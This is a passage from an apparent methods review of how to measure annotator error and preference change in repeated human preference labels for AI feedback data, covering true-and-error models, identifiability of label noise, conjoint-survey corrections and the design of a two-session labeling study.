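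The strongest evidence comes from Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*. They tested 136 students in three experiments, with two visits a week apart and several blocks of choices at each visit. Each block presented the ten pairs from a set of five gambles twice, with the positions swapped. Eighteen students reversed all 20 choices between two blocks at least once, for a total of 410 complete reversals. If choices were independent, the probability of a complete reversal between two given blocks would be at most one in a million. Even if every student had completed 20 blocks for each of the three sets of gambles, the expected number would have been below 0.1.

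Smaller changes also appear in the averages. In the first experiment, students agreed with themselves on 86 percent of choices within blocks and 80 percent between blocks. Treating blocks as sessions and applying the two-session formula to these averages gives an error rate and a switch rate of about 0.08 each. These figures are rough because the averages combine students with different error rates and gaps ranging from minutes to a week. A habit of clicking the same button would also make d look smaller, since the positions were swapped within blocks but matched between them.

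The gap was much narrower in the third experiment, where Birnbaum and Bahra mixed all three sets of gambles in blocks of 107 choices. Agreement was 77 percent within blocks and 75 percent between them, for an error rate of 0.13 and a switch rate of 0.04. Only one of the 42 students showed a complete reversal, compared with ten of 51 in the first experiment. Longer blocks give preferences more time to change and students more time to forget earlier choices, and either could raise the within-block error rate. The result supports the complaint that the choice of block boundaries matters, but 38 of the 42 students still failed at least one of Birnbaum's two tests of independence at the 1 percent level.

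Given these results, independent draws from a fixed distribution poorly describe how people choose between gambles over a long experiment. The results do not establish that preferences change only between blocks, and Birnbaum accepts that a more general model would allow changes at any point. Sessions on separate days would give a feedback study more natural boundaries than blocks within an hour, but Cha and colleagues say that similar concerns apply even when the sets of choices are fully separated in time. Researchers would also need to test whether annotators' preferences between AI responses behave like students' preferences between gambles.

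### Preferences that drift

The basic true-and-error model allows preferences to differ between sessions but doesn't describe how they change. Birnbaum and Wan model the change as a Markov process, in which the probability of each possible next preference depends only on the current one. Someone may keep the same preference for several sessions, move to a similar one, and later move again. Random errors affect the labels as in the basic model.

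Birnbaum and Wan contrast this gradual drift with three other possibilities. The four differ in the reversal rates they imply for a single comparison:

| True preferences | Within and between sessions | Effect of a longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stay fixed | W = B | None |
| Come from a fresh draw for each choice | W = B | None |
| Come from a fresh draw for each session | B exceeds W | None |
| Drift gradually | B exceeds W | B rises, then levels off |

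Two sessions can at best separate the first two rows from the last two. It takes at least three to find out whether reversals become more common as the gap between sessions grows. For example, suppose an annotator has a 10 percent chance of switching preference between one session and the next, in either direction. The switch rate is 0.10 across one step, 0.18 across two and 0.34 across five, because some later switches undo earlier ones. The rate approaches 0.50 in the long run. With an error rate of 0.10, the between-session reversal rate rises from 0.24 across one step to 0.40 across five.

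Birnbaum and Wan simulated people whose preferences drifted between sessions and people whose preferences were drawn afresh for each session, with the same error rate of 0.10 and the same long-run share of each preference. Fitting the basic true-and-error model to 10,000 sessions recovered the correct error rate in both cases but did not distinguish them. Comparing consecutive sessions did. A simulated person who gave one particular pattern of three answers gave it again in the next session 65 percent of the time with drift and 24 percent of the time with fresh draws.

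Such differences are much harder to detect in one person's data. When Birnbaum and Wan cut the drifting data into 100 simulated people with 20 sessions each, the test for an effect of distance was significant for only 40 of them. This weakens the objection that no participant in Regenwetter's experiment had significant results in all three sets of gambles. If each test had a 40 percent chance of detecting a real change and the tests were independent, only about 6 percent of people, or roughly one in 18, would have significant results in all three.

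Measuring the gap between sessions is also difficult. In a standard continuous-time Markov model, an hour between two sessions on the same afternoon has the same effect as an hour overnight. Birnbaum and Wan suggest fitting the model with several time scales and keeping the one that fits best. They also sketch a study in which students would come in for one hour a week for 20 weeks and complete ten short sessions each time. Half would take a course on decision making, so the researchers could see whether learning affects how preferences change. They knew of no existing study that met these requirements.

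### Comparisons that change together

A single comparison gives little evidence about why a label changed, but several comparisons that depend on the same consideration give more. Suppose an annotator compares a concise response with a detailed one for each of ten prompts, and repeats this in later sessions. If the annotator comes to care more about detail, many of the ten preferences should change at the same time. Independent errors would instead produce scattered changes.

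With the earlier figures of e = 0.10 and d = 0.19, an annotator who labels ten comparisons once in each of two sessions is expected to reverse three labels, whether the ten preferences change independently or all at once. But the chance of eight or more reversals is less than 0.2 percent if the preferences change independently and about 14 percent if they all change together. Only the way reversals cluster within annotators therefore reveals the shared change. Birnbaum's test for reversals that occur together applies this principle by checking whether the number of reversals varies more from one pair of sessions to another than independent choices would allow.

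A small shift in how a person weighs things can completely reverse their order of preference. Birnbaum illustrates this with five gambles, A to E, that range from a 46 percent chance of $22.40 to a 29 percent chance of $28. One number controls how the person weighs probabilities. As it falls gradually from 0.7 to 0.4, the preference order changes from ABCDE to BCADE, then to DCEBA, and finally to EDCBA. The person's preferences would stay orderly throughout, and sessions close together would look more alike than sessions far apart.

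One student in Birnbaum and Bahra's first experiment changed in a similar way. By the end of the first visit, all 60 of the student's choices in a block fitted three consistent rankings, one for each set of gambles. During the second visit, a week later, one ranking reversed first. The other two had reversed by the twelfth block, when all 60 choices were the opposite of those at the end of the first visit. In both of the sets whose rankings reversed later, the student had to choose between a larger top prize and something safer, either a better chance of winning or a higher minimum prize. A greater attraction to the top prize would explain both changes. In the set whose ranking reversed first, the top prize was always $100.

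Even with linked comparisons, a misread instruction can look like a change of preference. An annotator who misunderstands the instructions and picks the worse response throughout a session would reverse nearly every choice at once. The true-and-error model would count this as a change of preference, because it assumes that errors on different comparisons are independent. The student's record is harder to explain this way, since one ranking reversed while the other two stayed the same. A feedback study could look for the same pattern by including several groups of comparisons, each testing a different consideration. A shift in preference toward detail should reverse choices between concise and detailed responses but not choices between correct and incorrect answers, whereas a misread instruction would reverse both.

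## What can repeated labels not tell apart?

Repeats and retests show how quickly an annotator's labels change, but they often can't show why. For example, one annotator might always prefer response A but choose the wrong label 10 percent of the time, while another never errs but forms a new preference each time, which favors A 90 percent of the time. Each label from either annotator is A with probability 0.90, whatever the earlier labels were. Both are therefore equally likely to produce any given sequence of labels, so adding more repeats can't tell them apart.

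For any error rate e, a fixed preference for A produces the same distribution of labels as an error-free preference that the annotator redraws each time and that favors A with probability 1−e. A mix of redrawn preferences and errors can also produce this distribution. For example, an annotator who favors A in 95 percent of draws and errs 5.6 percent of the time picks A about 90 percent of the time, as does an annotator with a fixed preference for A and a 10 percent error rate.

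Adding sessions does not remove the ambiguity between annotator error and changing preferences. An annotator might pick A 90 percent of the time in some weeks and 10 percent in others. Retests can detect that shift, but the unusual labels within each week could still be either slips or passing preferences. Birnbaum and Wan simulated independent draws that were compatible with either a mixture of coherent rankings or one fixed set of preferences with errors, and they could not recover the proportions of the mixture.

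### Is "error" a finding or a convention?

The true-and-error model treats any change in preference within a session as error, which Birnbaum and Wan call a simplifying assumption. A study can find that labels reverse less often within a session than between sessions, but the labels alone can't show that the reversals within a session are mistakes, so counting them as mistakes is a convention.

Birnbaum and Wan define errors and true changes by their causes. A true change occurs when someone evaluates, weighs or combines the information differently. But the experiment sorts reversals by timing. If an annotator reverses a label ten minutes later because they care more about brevity on the second reading, that is a true change by definition, but it still raises the estimated error rate.

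Chew and colleagues include variation from one labeling session to another in situational noise. An irritable mood that lasts all afternoon and changes an annotator's choices would be noise in their framework, but a change of true preference in Birnbaum's.

The estimate of what people want depends on whether inconsistent choices are counted as preference or as error. Ghafouri and colleagues consider an annotator who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts. If the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently, they regard it as a weak preference that is defensible to train on. If the annotator picks A 75 percent of the time in every session, the true-and-error model instead estimates a constant preference for A and an error rate of 0.25.

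### Evidence from outside the labels

One way to find out whether a label was a mistake is to ask the person who gave it. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for natural language inference, a task in which annotators judge whether a text makes a statement true, makes it false or leaves it open. Four annotators labeled 500 items and wrote an explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it accepted their own explanation.

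The annotators upheld 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89 percent. In one rejected case, an annotator had read that a newspaper might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and decided that this made a price of $5 true. The same annotator rejected the explanation on review. The original label looks like a simple misreading, which no one could have identified from a reversal rate alone.

The 11 percent they did not uphold is not an estimate of e, though. The annotators saw everyone's explanations together, so some may have changed their minds after reading a better argument. The review can also contain mistakes. If all 1,933 explanations were sound and annotators gave the wrong verdict 5 percent of the time, they would still reject about 97.

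The economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) took a similar approach with lotteries in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first asked participants which axioms, or rules of consistent choice, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. One example is that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to fit the axioms, which suggests that they saw the original choices as mistakes.

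One objection to this evidence is that the procedure teaches people what to say. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both existing ways of testing whether such choices are mistakes involve some "education" or "preaching". In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people kept violating axioms even after reading arguments for them. Reflection is also less useful where no rule applies. An annotator who overlooked a false statement can recognize the oversight, but someone who now prefers the other goldfish poem has no standard to check the earlier choice against.

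Response times might also help. In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that mistakes were correlated with response times. Such a correlation could help a researcher estimate how likely a label is to be a mistake, but not determine whether a particular label is one. An annotator may answer slowly because they are distracted, or because they are careful and find two responses almost equally good.

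Linked comparisons can reveal some changes of preference within a session. *Supplement to Birnbaum and Quan (2020)* describes simulated sessions in which people made three related choices twice. In half of the main simulations, their true preferences changed between the two rounds. With a real error rate of 0.10, the estimated rates ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 when preferences drifted gradually and from 0.26 to 0.30 when people adopted an entirely new set. The test of fit rejected the model in all 24 simulations with such changes, because several preferences changed together.

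Each of these simulations had 10,000 sessions, far more than most labeling studies could afford. With 1,000 sessions, the mildest of the 24 violations would put the test statistic at about the rejection threshold, so the test would miss it roughly half the time. The method also works only if a temporary preference lasts long enough to affect several labels.

### How many labels are enough?

Even if every reversal is an error, two labels may be too few to estimate the true share. Two interchangeable labels provide two independent figures, the share of labels for A and the reversal rate. These are enough to estimate the true share, p, and the error rate, e, if errors are equally likely in both directions.

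They may not be equally likely. Suppose response A is well written but contains a false statement that is easy to miss. Annotators who would prefer B because of that statement may overlook it and pick A, while those who prefer A anyway have less reason to pick B by mistake. Let e_A be the error rate of people who truly prefer A, and e_B the error rate of people who truly prefer B. The two figures are then

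P = p(1−e_A) + (1−p)e_B

R = 2p·e_A(1−e_A) + 2(1−p)·e_B(1−e_B).

These are two equations with three unknowns. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives two solutions that produce the same two-label data apart from rounding. The middle rows of this table show these solutions, and the outer rows show the most extreme ones.

| True share p | e_A | e_B | AA | Reversals | BB | AAA | BBB |
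|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.84 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

In every row, 62 percent of the labels favor A, but the share of annotators who truly prefer A could be anywhere from 34 to 84 percent. Two labels per person therefore aren't enough to establish which response most people prefer. A researcher who assumes equal error rates will estimate 70 percent and won't be able to tell from the data whether that estimate is wrong.

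The last two columns show the shares of annotators who would give the same label three times. These shares differ from row to row, so a third label can identify all three unknowns, but the differences are small and detecting them takes many annotators. Even a researcher who knew that one of the two middle rows was correct would need about 400 annotators, each giving three labels, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold.

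Liu and colleagues prove that three labels are necessary and sufficient, under several assumptions. The labels must share one hidden true label, be independent of each other once that true label is fixed, and have the same error rates. They must also be informative, which for two options means that e_A and e_B don't add up to one. Each option must have a nonzero probability of being the true one. The result does not determine which hidden group is which, but requiring both error rates to be below one half does.

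Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, model an item's labels as draws from a mixture of multinomial distributions, one for each possible true label. They show that the parameters are identifiable if and only if each item has at least 2C−1 labels, where C is the number of classes. For two classes that means three labels, the same number that Liu and colleagues require. With more classes, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro require more labels than Liu and colleagues because they do not assume that the labels are informative.

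Both theorems concern items with a single true label, so to apply them to preferences, the three labels must come from the same annotator while that person's preference stays the same. Labels from three different annotators would work if the comparison had one right answer for everyone, but if people have different preferences, their labels have no hidden true label in common.

A related comparison may be able to supply the third label. In *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) study images that can have several labels at once, such as "fish" and "water". They prove that two noisy labels are not enough to identify the error rates for one of them, but three are enough if the other two are independent given the truth about the first. By the same reasoning, an annotator could label one comparison twice and a related one once. This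 would work if true preferences on the two comparisons tend to go together and the errors are independent.

Birnbaum and Quan's simulations show that linked comparisons can at least expose unequal error rates. They gave some sets of preferences an error rate of 0.05 and others 0.20, then fitted a model that assumed the rate did not depend on the true preference. Each set's true share was 0.25, but the model estimated 0.28 to 0.33 for the sets with few errors and 0.16 to 0.21 for those with many. The test of fit rejected the model every time. The most general true-and-error model, which Lee describes, avoids the assumption of equal rates by using a separate error rate for each true preference in each problem.

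### Remembering the first answer

An annotator who recognizes a comparison may repeat the earlier label, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Suppose the error rate is 0.20, so that independent labels would reverse 32 percent of the time, and annotators copy their first answer in a quarter of repeats. The within-session reversal rate W then falls to 0.24, and the estimated error rate falls to 0.14. The correction for error is now too small, so if the true share is 0.83, the estimate drops to 0.78.

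Memory can also be mistaken for a change of preference. If annotators have forgotten their answers by the next session, the between-session rate B returns to 0.32. The formula for the switch rate then gives 0.15, even though no preferences have changed. If annotators still remember some answers after a week, B falls as well and the false switch rate is smaller.

Comparing AB with BA does not detect this problem, because copying makes both less common by the same amount. Adding a third label does not by itself solve it either. The theorems on three labels require the labels to be independent, and Li and colleagues prove that, in their setting, three labels are not enough when two of them are dependent.

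### Error rates that vary

Chew and colleagues analyzed the natural language inference labels described above and found evidence that item difficulty, stable differences between annotators and situational noise all contribute to labeling error. A single average error rate doesn't capture this variation, so using it to adjust individual comparisons can correct some too much and others too little.

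If an easy comparison has an error rate of 0.05 and a hard one has an error rate of 0.30, pooling their reversals gives an estimated error rate of 0.15 for both. If everyone truly prefers A in the hard comparison, 70 percent of labels favor A, and the pooled correction raises this only to 79 percent. The remaining 21 percent looks like a minority preference but is entirely error. If 80 percent truly prefer A in the easy comparison, the same correction gives 89 percent, which removes almost half of the real 20 percent minority.

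Differences between annotators distort the estimate of p more when carelessness is related to preference. In a hypothetical example, half the annotators err 5 percent of the time and prefer B by 80 to 20. The other half err 30 percent of the time and prefer A by the same margin. The true share preferring A is 0.50, but the model estimates 0.39. As in Birnbaum and Quan's simulations, the model underestimates the preference that people report less reliably. If carelessness and preference are unrelated, the distortion is usually small.

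### Consistent mistakes

An annotator who makes the same mistake every time produces no reversals. In an example invented by Chew and colleagues, an annotator without medical knowledge sees the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures twice and marks it false both times. The matching labels would suggest an error rate of zero. An annotator who always picks the longer response without reading either would look equally reliable.

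The same happens when annotators misunderstand what they are supposed to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may repeat their own labels month after month, so consistency checks can't detect the difference. The researchers suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criterion, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups.

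Whether a label counts as an error depends on the standard. If a developer wants to know which response is more informative, an annotator who values emotional support may choose the more supportive one instead. That label is not an error in the model's sense, because it correctly reports the annotator's preference, but it is still a wrong answer to the developer's question. If 20 percent of annotators consistently apply another criterion, the estimated true share can be off by as much as 20 percentage points while the estimated error rate stays the same.

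The review by Weber-Genzel and colleagues suggests that annotators miss many of these cases when they check their own work. Among explanations for the label "neutral", 153 lacked approval from their own author, from a majority of the other three annotators, or from both. In 92 of those cases, the author approved the explanation but a majority of the others did not. The others may have caught a consistent misreading, or the author may have had a legitimate interpretation that they did not share.

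### Annotators with no preference

Someone who has no preference and picks at random has an apparent error rate of one half, at which p, the true share of preferences for A, can't be estimated. Sampling error can still make it look as if this person had a preference. If the observed reversal rate happens to be 0.48, the estimated error rate is 0.40. The estimate of p would then be 0.25 if 45% of the labels were for A, and 0.75 if 55% were.

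An annotator who truly favors each response on half of all readings produces the same labels as one who picks at random. To tell the two apart, someone has to judge the content, as Ghafouri and colleagues did.

Two labels per person may not be enough to tell whether all annotators sometimes err or some have no preference. Suppose that 80 percent of annotators prefer A, 20 percent prefer B, and everyone errs 10 percent of the time. If each person labels the same pair twice, 65 percent will choose A both times, 17 percent will choose B both times, and 18 percent will switch. The same figures would result if nobody misreported a preference, but 56 percent always chose A, 8 percent always chose B, and 36 percent had no preference and tossed a coin each time.

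A third label separates these two groups, since 58 percent of the first would choose A all three times, compared with 60.5 percent of the second. More generally, three labels can identify the share of people with no preference if those people choose at random and everyone else has the same error rate. If A and B are equally popular, it takes four. Without those restrictions on the error rates, the theorem that Nguyen and colleagues use requires five labels from each annotator on the same comparison, because there are now three hidden groups (people who prefer A, people who prefer B and people with no preference).

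## How should a repeated-labeling study of feedback data be run?

Political scientists already use repeated choices to measure error in conjoint surveys, which closely resemble preference labeling. Respondents see two options side by side, such as two candidates for office, each described by randomly assigned attributes, and choose one. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, gave respondents the same choice twice and estimated the error rate from how often their answers changed. Their design is a good starting point for feedback data, although some of their findings may not hold for long written responses.

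### The repeated task in paired-choice surveys

Clayton and colleagues reran eight published studies, on topics including housing developments, climate agreements and immigration, with 3,289 new respondents. Each respondent answered five questions from a study and then a sixth, which repeated the first with the positions of the two options swapped. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check.

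Self-agreement ranged from 73.0 to 80.7 percent across the eight studies and averaged 77 percent. Self-agreement of 75 percent means a reversal rate of 0.25 and an error rate of about 0.15. In another survey, respondents who answered twice, a week apart, repeated 79.5 percent of their choices between candidates but 87 to 97 percent of their answers to simpler questions about party and policy.

None of the 9,472 respondents across the project's thirteen surveys reported noticing a repeated question, but this is limited evidence that the repeats went unnoticed. In an appendix, Clayton and colleagues describe asking 134 respondents how they had reached their final choice and whether anything had given them second thoughts. Nobody mentioned the repeat, but the researchers had not asked them whether they had seen the pair before.

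Reliability did not vary systematically with the options' attributes. Clayton and colleagues measured self-agreement on 48 pairs of news articles in two separate samples. If some pairs were much harder than others, the same pairs should have had low agreement in both samples, but the correlation was only 0.23 and not statistically significant. Across types of respondents, the correlation was 0.85. People aged 18 to 24, for example, agreed with themselves about 65 percent of the time, and people aged 55 or over about 86 percent. The first sample had only about 50 respondents per pair, which gives each pair's agreement rate a standard error of about six percentage points, so the study could have missed moderate differences between pairs.

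Clayton and colleagues correct an observed share with the formula given earlier, p = (P − e)/(1 − 2e), and extend it to differences between shares. Errors shrink every such difference to 1 − 2e times its true size. If adding a summary to a response raises the observed share of annotators who pick it by 7 percentage points, and e = 0.15, the true effect is 0.07/0.70, or 10 points.

The correction assumes that each respondent has the same preference at both presentations and that errors are independent. Respondents may have different error rates as long as these are unrelated to their preferences. Anyone comparing groups needs a separate error rate for each group. In the eight studies, correcting the groups separately reversed the direction of about 5 percent of the differences between them. A developer who compares younger and older annotators without correcting each group separately could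 also get the direction of a difference wrong.

Clayton and colleagues also have to assume that reversals are errors. They accept that researchers should not apply the correction if nobody makes errors and choices follow a random-utility model, in which the value a person places on each option varies from one choice to the next. This exception matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry rule can be derived from a random-utility model. Clayton and colleagues reject such models for most conjoint surveys, partly because people violate expected utility theory. But that theory is about choice under risk, and people could violate it and still have preferences that vary.

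### What may not carry over to model responses

Conjoint questions are easy to forget because every table has the same rows and only the entries change. Annotators would much more easily recognize a repeated poem about a goldfish, even after several other comparisons.

A single error rate is also harder to justify for feedback data than for surveys, because feedback data routinely mix easy and difficult comparisons. Clayton and colleagues lowered reliability in surveys by making the options unusual. When they removed party labels, respondents repeated 78 to 82 percent of their choices between candidates with consistently liberal or conservative platforms, but only 66 to 73 percent of their choices between candidates with mixed platforms. The researchers consider the mixed platforms unrealistic for elections.

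The easiest of the four methods that Clayton and colleagues propose is to borrow an error rate from a similar study. Their own data suggest caution, because the error rate differed widely between two similar surveys. In one, which used the two-session design described earlier, respondents judged eight pairs of housing developments twice in one sitting and twice more two weeks later. These respondents, volunteers on a Harvard research platform, agreed with themselves 88 percent of the time within a sitting and 79 percent between sittings. The formulas give an error rate of 0.06 and a switch rate of 0.12. In the other survey, on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, agreement was 61 percent within a sitting and 55 percent between sittings, and the error rate was 0.27.

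If 62 percent of labels favor response A, correcting for the volunteers' error rate gives a true share of 64 percent, while correcting for the Prolific error rate gives 76 percent. The size of the gap between the platforms needs checking, because the same table gives another survey an overall figure higher than those for both of its subgroups, which is impossible. Still, it would be unwise to apply one group of annotators' error rate to another group without testing it.

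Clayton and colleagues can also estimate reliability without repeating questions. They measure how often respondents make the same choice when two questions differ in seven attributes, six, five and so on, then extend the trend to zero differences. The result came close to the direct estimate in all eight studies. Ordinary model responses aren't built from randomly assigned attributes, so a feedback study needs actual repeats.

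### Which comparisons to repeat

A study could ask 50 annotators to complete two sessions of 48 comparisons each. Eight comparisons would appear twice in the first session and twice more in the second. The remaining 32 slots in each session would be filled with new comparisons from the ordinary labeling queue, so most of the work would still produce training data. Each annotator would label each of the eight repeated comparisons four times, giving 400 sets of four labels in all.

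Researchers should choose the repeated comparisons at random, before seeing any labels. Choosing disputed comparisons would probably produce an unusually high reversal rate. Abercrombie and colleagues selected items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so their finding that people changed about a quarter of their labels may overstate the rate for ordinary items. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), the texts with the most initial disagreement between annotators also had the scores that changed most on a second reading.

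Each annotator should repeat a different set of eight comparisons, so that the repeats cover up to 400 comparisons and a few unusual ones don't dominate the result. Each set could be half easy and half hard, since the two kinds need separate estimates. An existing reward model can sort them, because a comparison is probably easy if the model gives its two responses very different scores.

### Spacing and recognition

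Clayton and colleagues placed four other questions between a choice and its repeat. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) placed at least 12 other items between repeats. In that study, eight annotators judged how similar pairs of model responses were, with related prompts spread across the session and no repeats in the first or last positions. Twelve intervening items is a sensible minimum for preferences between responses, and those items should resemble the repeated comparisons in topic and length so that none stands out.

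Spacing out repeats within a session may not stop annotators from remembering their earlier labels. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) found that 60 percent of respondents could reproduce an earlier answer after about 20 minutes, and estimated that 17 percent did so from memory. Neither longer gaps within the survey nor a task designed to interfere with memory made a difference. If annotators copied 17 percent of their labels on repeats within a session but none between sessions, a true W of 0.18 would fall to 0.15. With B = 0.30, the estimated switch rate would rise from 0.19 to 0.21.

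Researchers should test whether annotators recognize repeated comparisons, for example by showing them a mixture of old and new comparisons at the end of the second session and asking which ones they had seen before and what they had chosen. Asking after the first session would alert annotators to the repeats in the second. A lower reversal rate on recognized comparisons would suggest that annotators were copying their earlier answers, but would not prove it. *Memory Effects* (2023) found that people recall extreme answers better, so annotators may remember a comparison because their preference was strong, and strong preferences may be more stable anyway.

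Pay should not depend on self-agreement during the study. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes basing bonuses on it, which makes sense for managing annotators but gives them a reason to memorize their answers. They could also earn the bonus by always picking the longer response. It would be better to tell annotators that some comparisons may recur and that they should judge each one afresh.

Unusually stable labels may also be a sign that a supposedly human annotator used a language model, as Shvets (2026) suggests in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*. Shvets compared an expert who repeatedly labeled passages of three Sumerian myths with language models given the same task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the expert's self-agreement was 0.17 to 0.29 and the models' was 0.50 to 0.85. But the study had only one expert, who waited weeks or months between rounds, while the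 models started again almost immediately. High self-agreement might therefore justify checking an annotator's work more closely, but not excluding the annotator.

### Switching sides

Switching the responses' positions exposes annotators who favor one side of the screen. Suppose a share k of annotators always click the same side and everyone else reverses at rate R. If the responses stay in place, the reversal rate is (1−k)R. If they switch places, everyone with the habit picks the other response, so the rate rises by k to (1−k)R + k.

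In three surveys, Clayton and colleagues switched the options for some respondents, chosen at random. Self-agreement was 2 to 3 percentage points higher when the options stayed in place, so k would be 0.02 to 0.03. (A footnote in the main article gives the opposite direction for two of the surveys, but the appendix's text and figures agree with each other.) Recognition could account for some of the difference, since people may more easily recognize a pair that looks exactly as it did before.

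A feedback study should randomize which option appears on which side, separately at every presentation. If the options always switch sides within a session and both sessions use the same sequence, a habit of choosing one side raises W more than B and hides some changes of preference. This could have happened in Birnbaum and Bahra's experiments.

Qiu and colleagues gave each annotator two pairs in which both responses were identical, as an attention check. Such pairs would also be useful in a preference study because neither response can be better. If annotators pick the left one much more than half the time, they probably favor that side.

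### Ties and strength of preference

Annotators differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' tie rates in pairwise judgments ranged from 0 to 25.7 percent, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. Discarding ties would remove about a quarter of one annotator's judgments and none of another's.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how a tie option complicates a retest. Ten participants judged pairs of model responses on a five-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle, and judged them again three days later. The study reports how often they preferred the same response both times. This measure counts a move from a slight preference to a tie the same as a complete reversal, whereas W and B count only reversals.

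The simplest solution is to have annotators pick a response, even if the choice is close, and then rate the strength of their preference on a scale whose lowest option is "no real preference". The formulas require the two-way choice, while the rating shows whether reversals are concentrated among weak preferences and identifies some of the people who had no preference. Researchers should group comparisons by the first strength rating, because a later one may already reflect a change of mind. Clayton and colleagues designed their correction only for choices between two options and expect ratings and rankings to contain more error.

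### The second session

*Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (2023) found that most respondents could not recall their earlier answers after four months, and Shvets waited between five weeks and ten months to allow for this forgetting. But a longer gap between labeling rounds also gives preferences more time to change. Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed two studies that varied the gap, one from minutes to days and the other from one week to a month, and in both, consistency fell as the gap grew.

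A two-week gap, which Abercrombie and colleagues used, is a reasonable compromise. If the budget allows, researchers could randomly assign some annotators to return after one week and others after eight. Comparing the groups would show whether reversals are more common after the longer gap, without anyone having to complete a third session.

Many annotators won't return for the second session. Of the 30 people who started the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. At that rate, a feedback study would have to recruit about 94 annotators to finish with 50. Those who return may also be more careful than those who leave, so researchers should compare the two groups' reversal rates in the first session. They should calculate the switch rate only from annotators who completed both sessions.

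Annotators should not be able to see their earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* hid them during the retest, and a labeling platform should also disable the back button and any history page. If researchers want to ask annotators why they reversed a label, they should wait until they have collected all four labels.

The instructions, interface and rating scale should stay the same, and annotators should receive no feedback between labeling sessions. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), annotators relabeled 10 percent of their examples after a week, but they also attended regular calibration sessions, so some changes in their labels could reflect new guidance instead of new preferences.

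Annotators' standards can also shift together. When two annotators in the Estonian study rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores, probably because both had come to use the scale in a similar way. In a preference study, a shared shift of this kind would look like many individual changes of mind.

A practice batch before the first session would reduce the effect of early learning. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured this kind of learning by having people label the same texts before and after a period of annotation work. Comparing the reversal rate within the first session to the rate within the second would show whether annotators had become more consistent.

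### How many labels does the study need?

In the earlier example, W = 0.18, B = 0.30 and d = (B − W)/(1 − 2W) = 0.19. If each reversal rate comes from 400 independent pairs of labels, calculating the standard error of d takes three steps.

First, each reversal rate has the usual standard error of a proportion:

SE(W) = √(0.18 × 0.82 / 400) = 0.019

SE(B) = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400) = 0.023.

The next step is to differentiate d with respect to each rate. A small increase in B raises d by 1/(1 − 2W) = 1.56 times that increase. A small increase in W lowers d by (1 − 2B)/(1 − 2W)² = 0.98 times that increase.

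Finally, the two contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

SE(d) = √((1.56 × 0.023)² + (0.98 × 0.019)²) = 0.04.

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.11 to 0.27. That is enough to show that some preferences changed, but not to estimate the rate closely. Halving the standard error would take four times as many pairs. If the true switch rate were only 0.05, the study would need about 2,200 pairs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing it from zero. A higher error rate also reduces precision. With the same switch rate but an error rate of 0.20 instead of 0.10, the standard error from 400 pairs of each kind almost doubles, to 0.08.

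The calculation assumes that W and B come from different sets of comparisons. Collecting several labels on the same comparison is more efficient, because each label contributes to more than one pair. The following table compares three designs that each use about 800 labels beyond the first on each comparison, with the same W and B:

| Design | Comparisons | Extra labels | Standard error of d |
|---|---|---|---|
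| Repeat 400 comparisons and retest another 400 | 800 | 800 | 0.040 |
| Label twice in the first session and once in the second | 400 | 800 | 0.033 |
| Label twice in each session | 267 | 801 | 0.032 |

The last two designs are almost equally precise, but only the last lets researchers check whether annotators were equally careful in both sessions. With 400 comparisons instead of 267, it has a standard error of 0.026. But annotators see each comparison four times, so they have more chances to recognize it.

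### When labels come from the same annotators

Some annotators reverse themselves more often than others, so labels from the same annotator are not independent. The standard adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per annotator and ρ is the share of variation in reversals due to differences between annotators.

Two studies suggest very different values of ρ. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, the self-agreement rates of the 16 annotators had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. With 200 items per annotator, chance alone would produce about 3.1 points, so ρ is about 0.005. In one of the housing surveys by Clayton and colleagues, respondents' characteristics accounted for 8.4 percent of the variation in within-session self-agreement, which implies a ρ of at least 0.08.

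For 400 pairs of each kind, the standard error of d becomes:

| Annotators | Comparisons per annotator | ρ = 0.005 | ρ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.044 | 0.082 |
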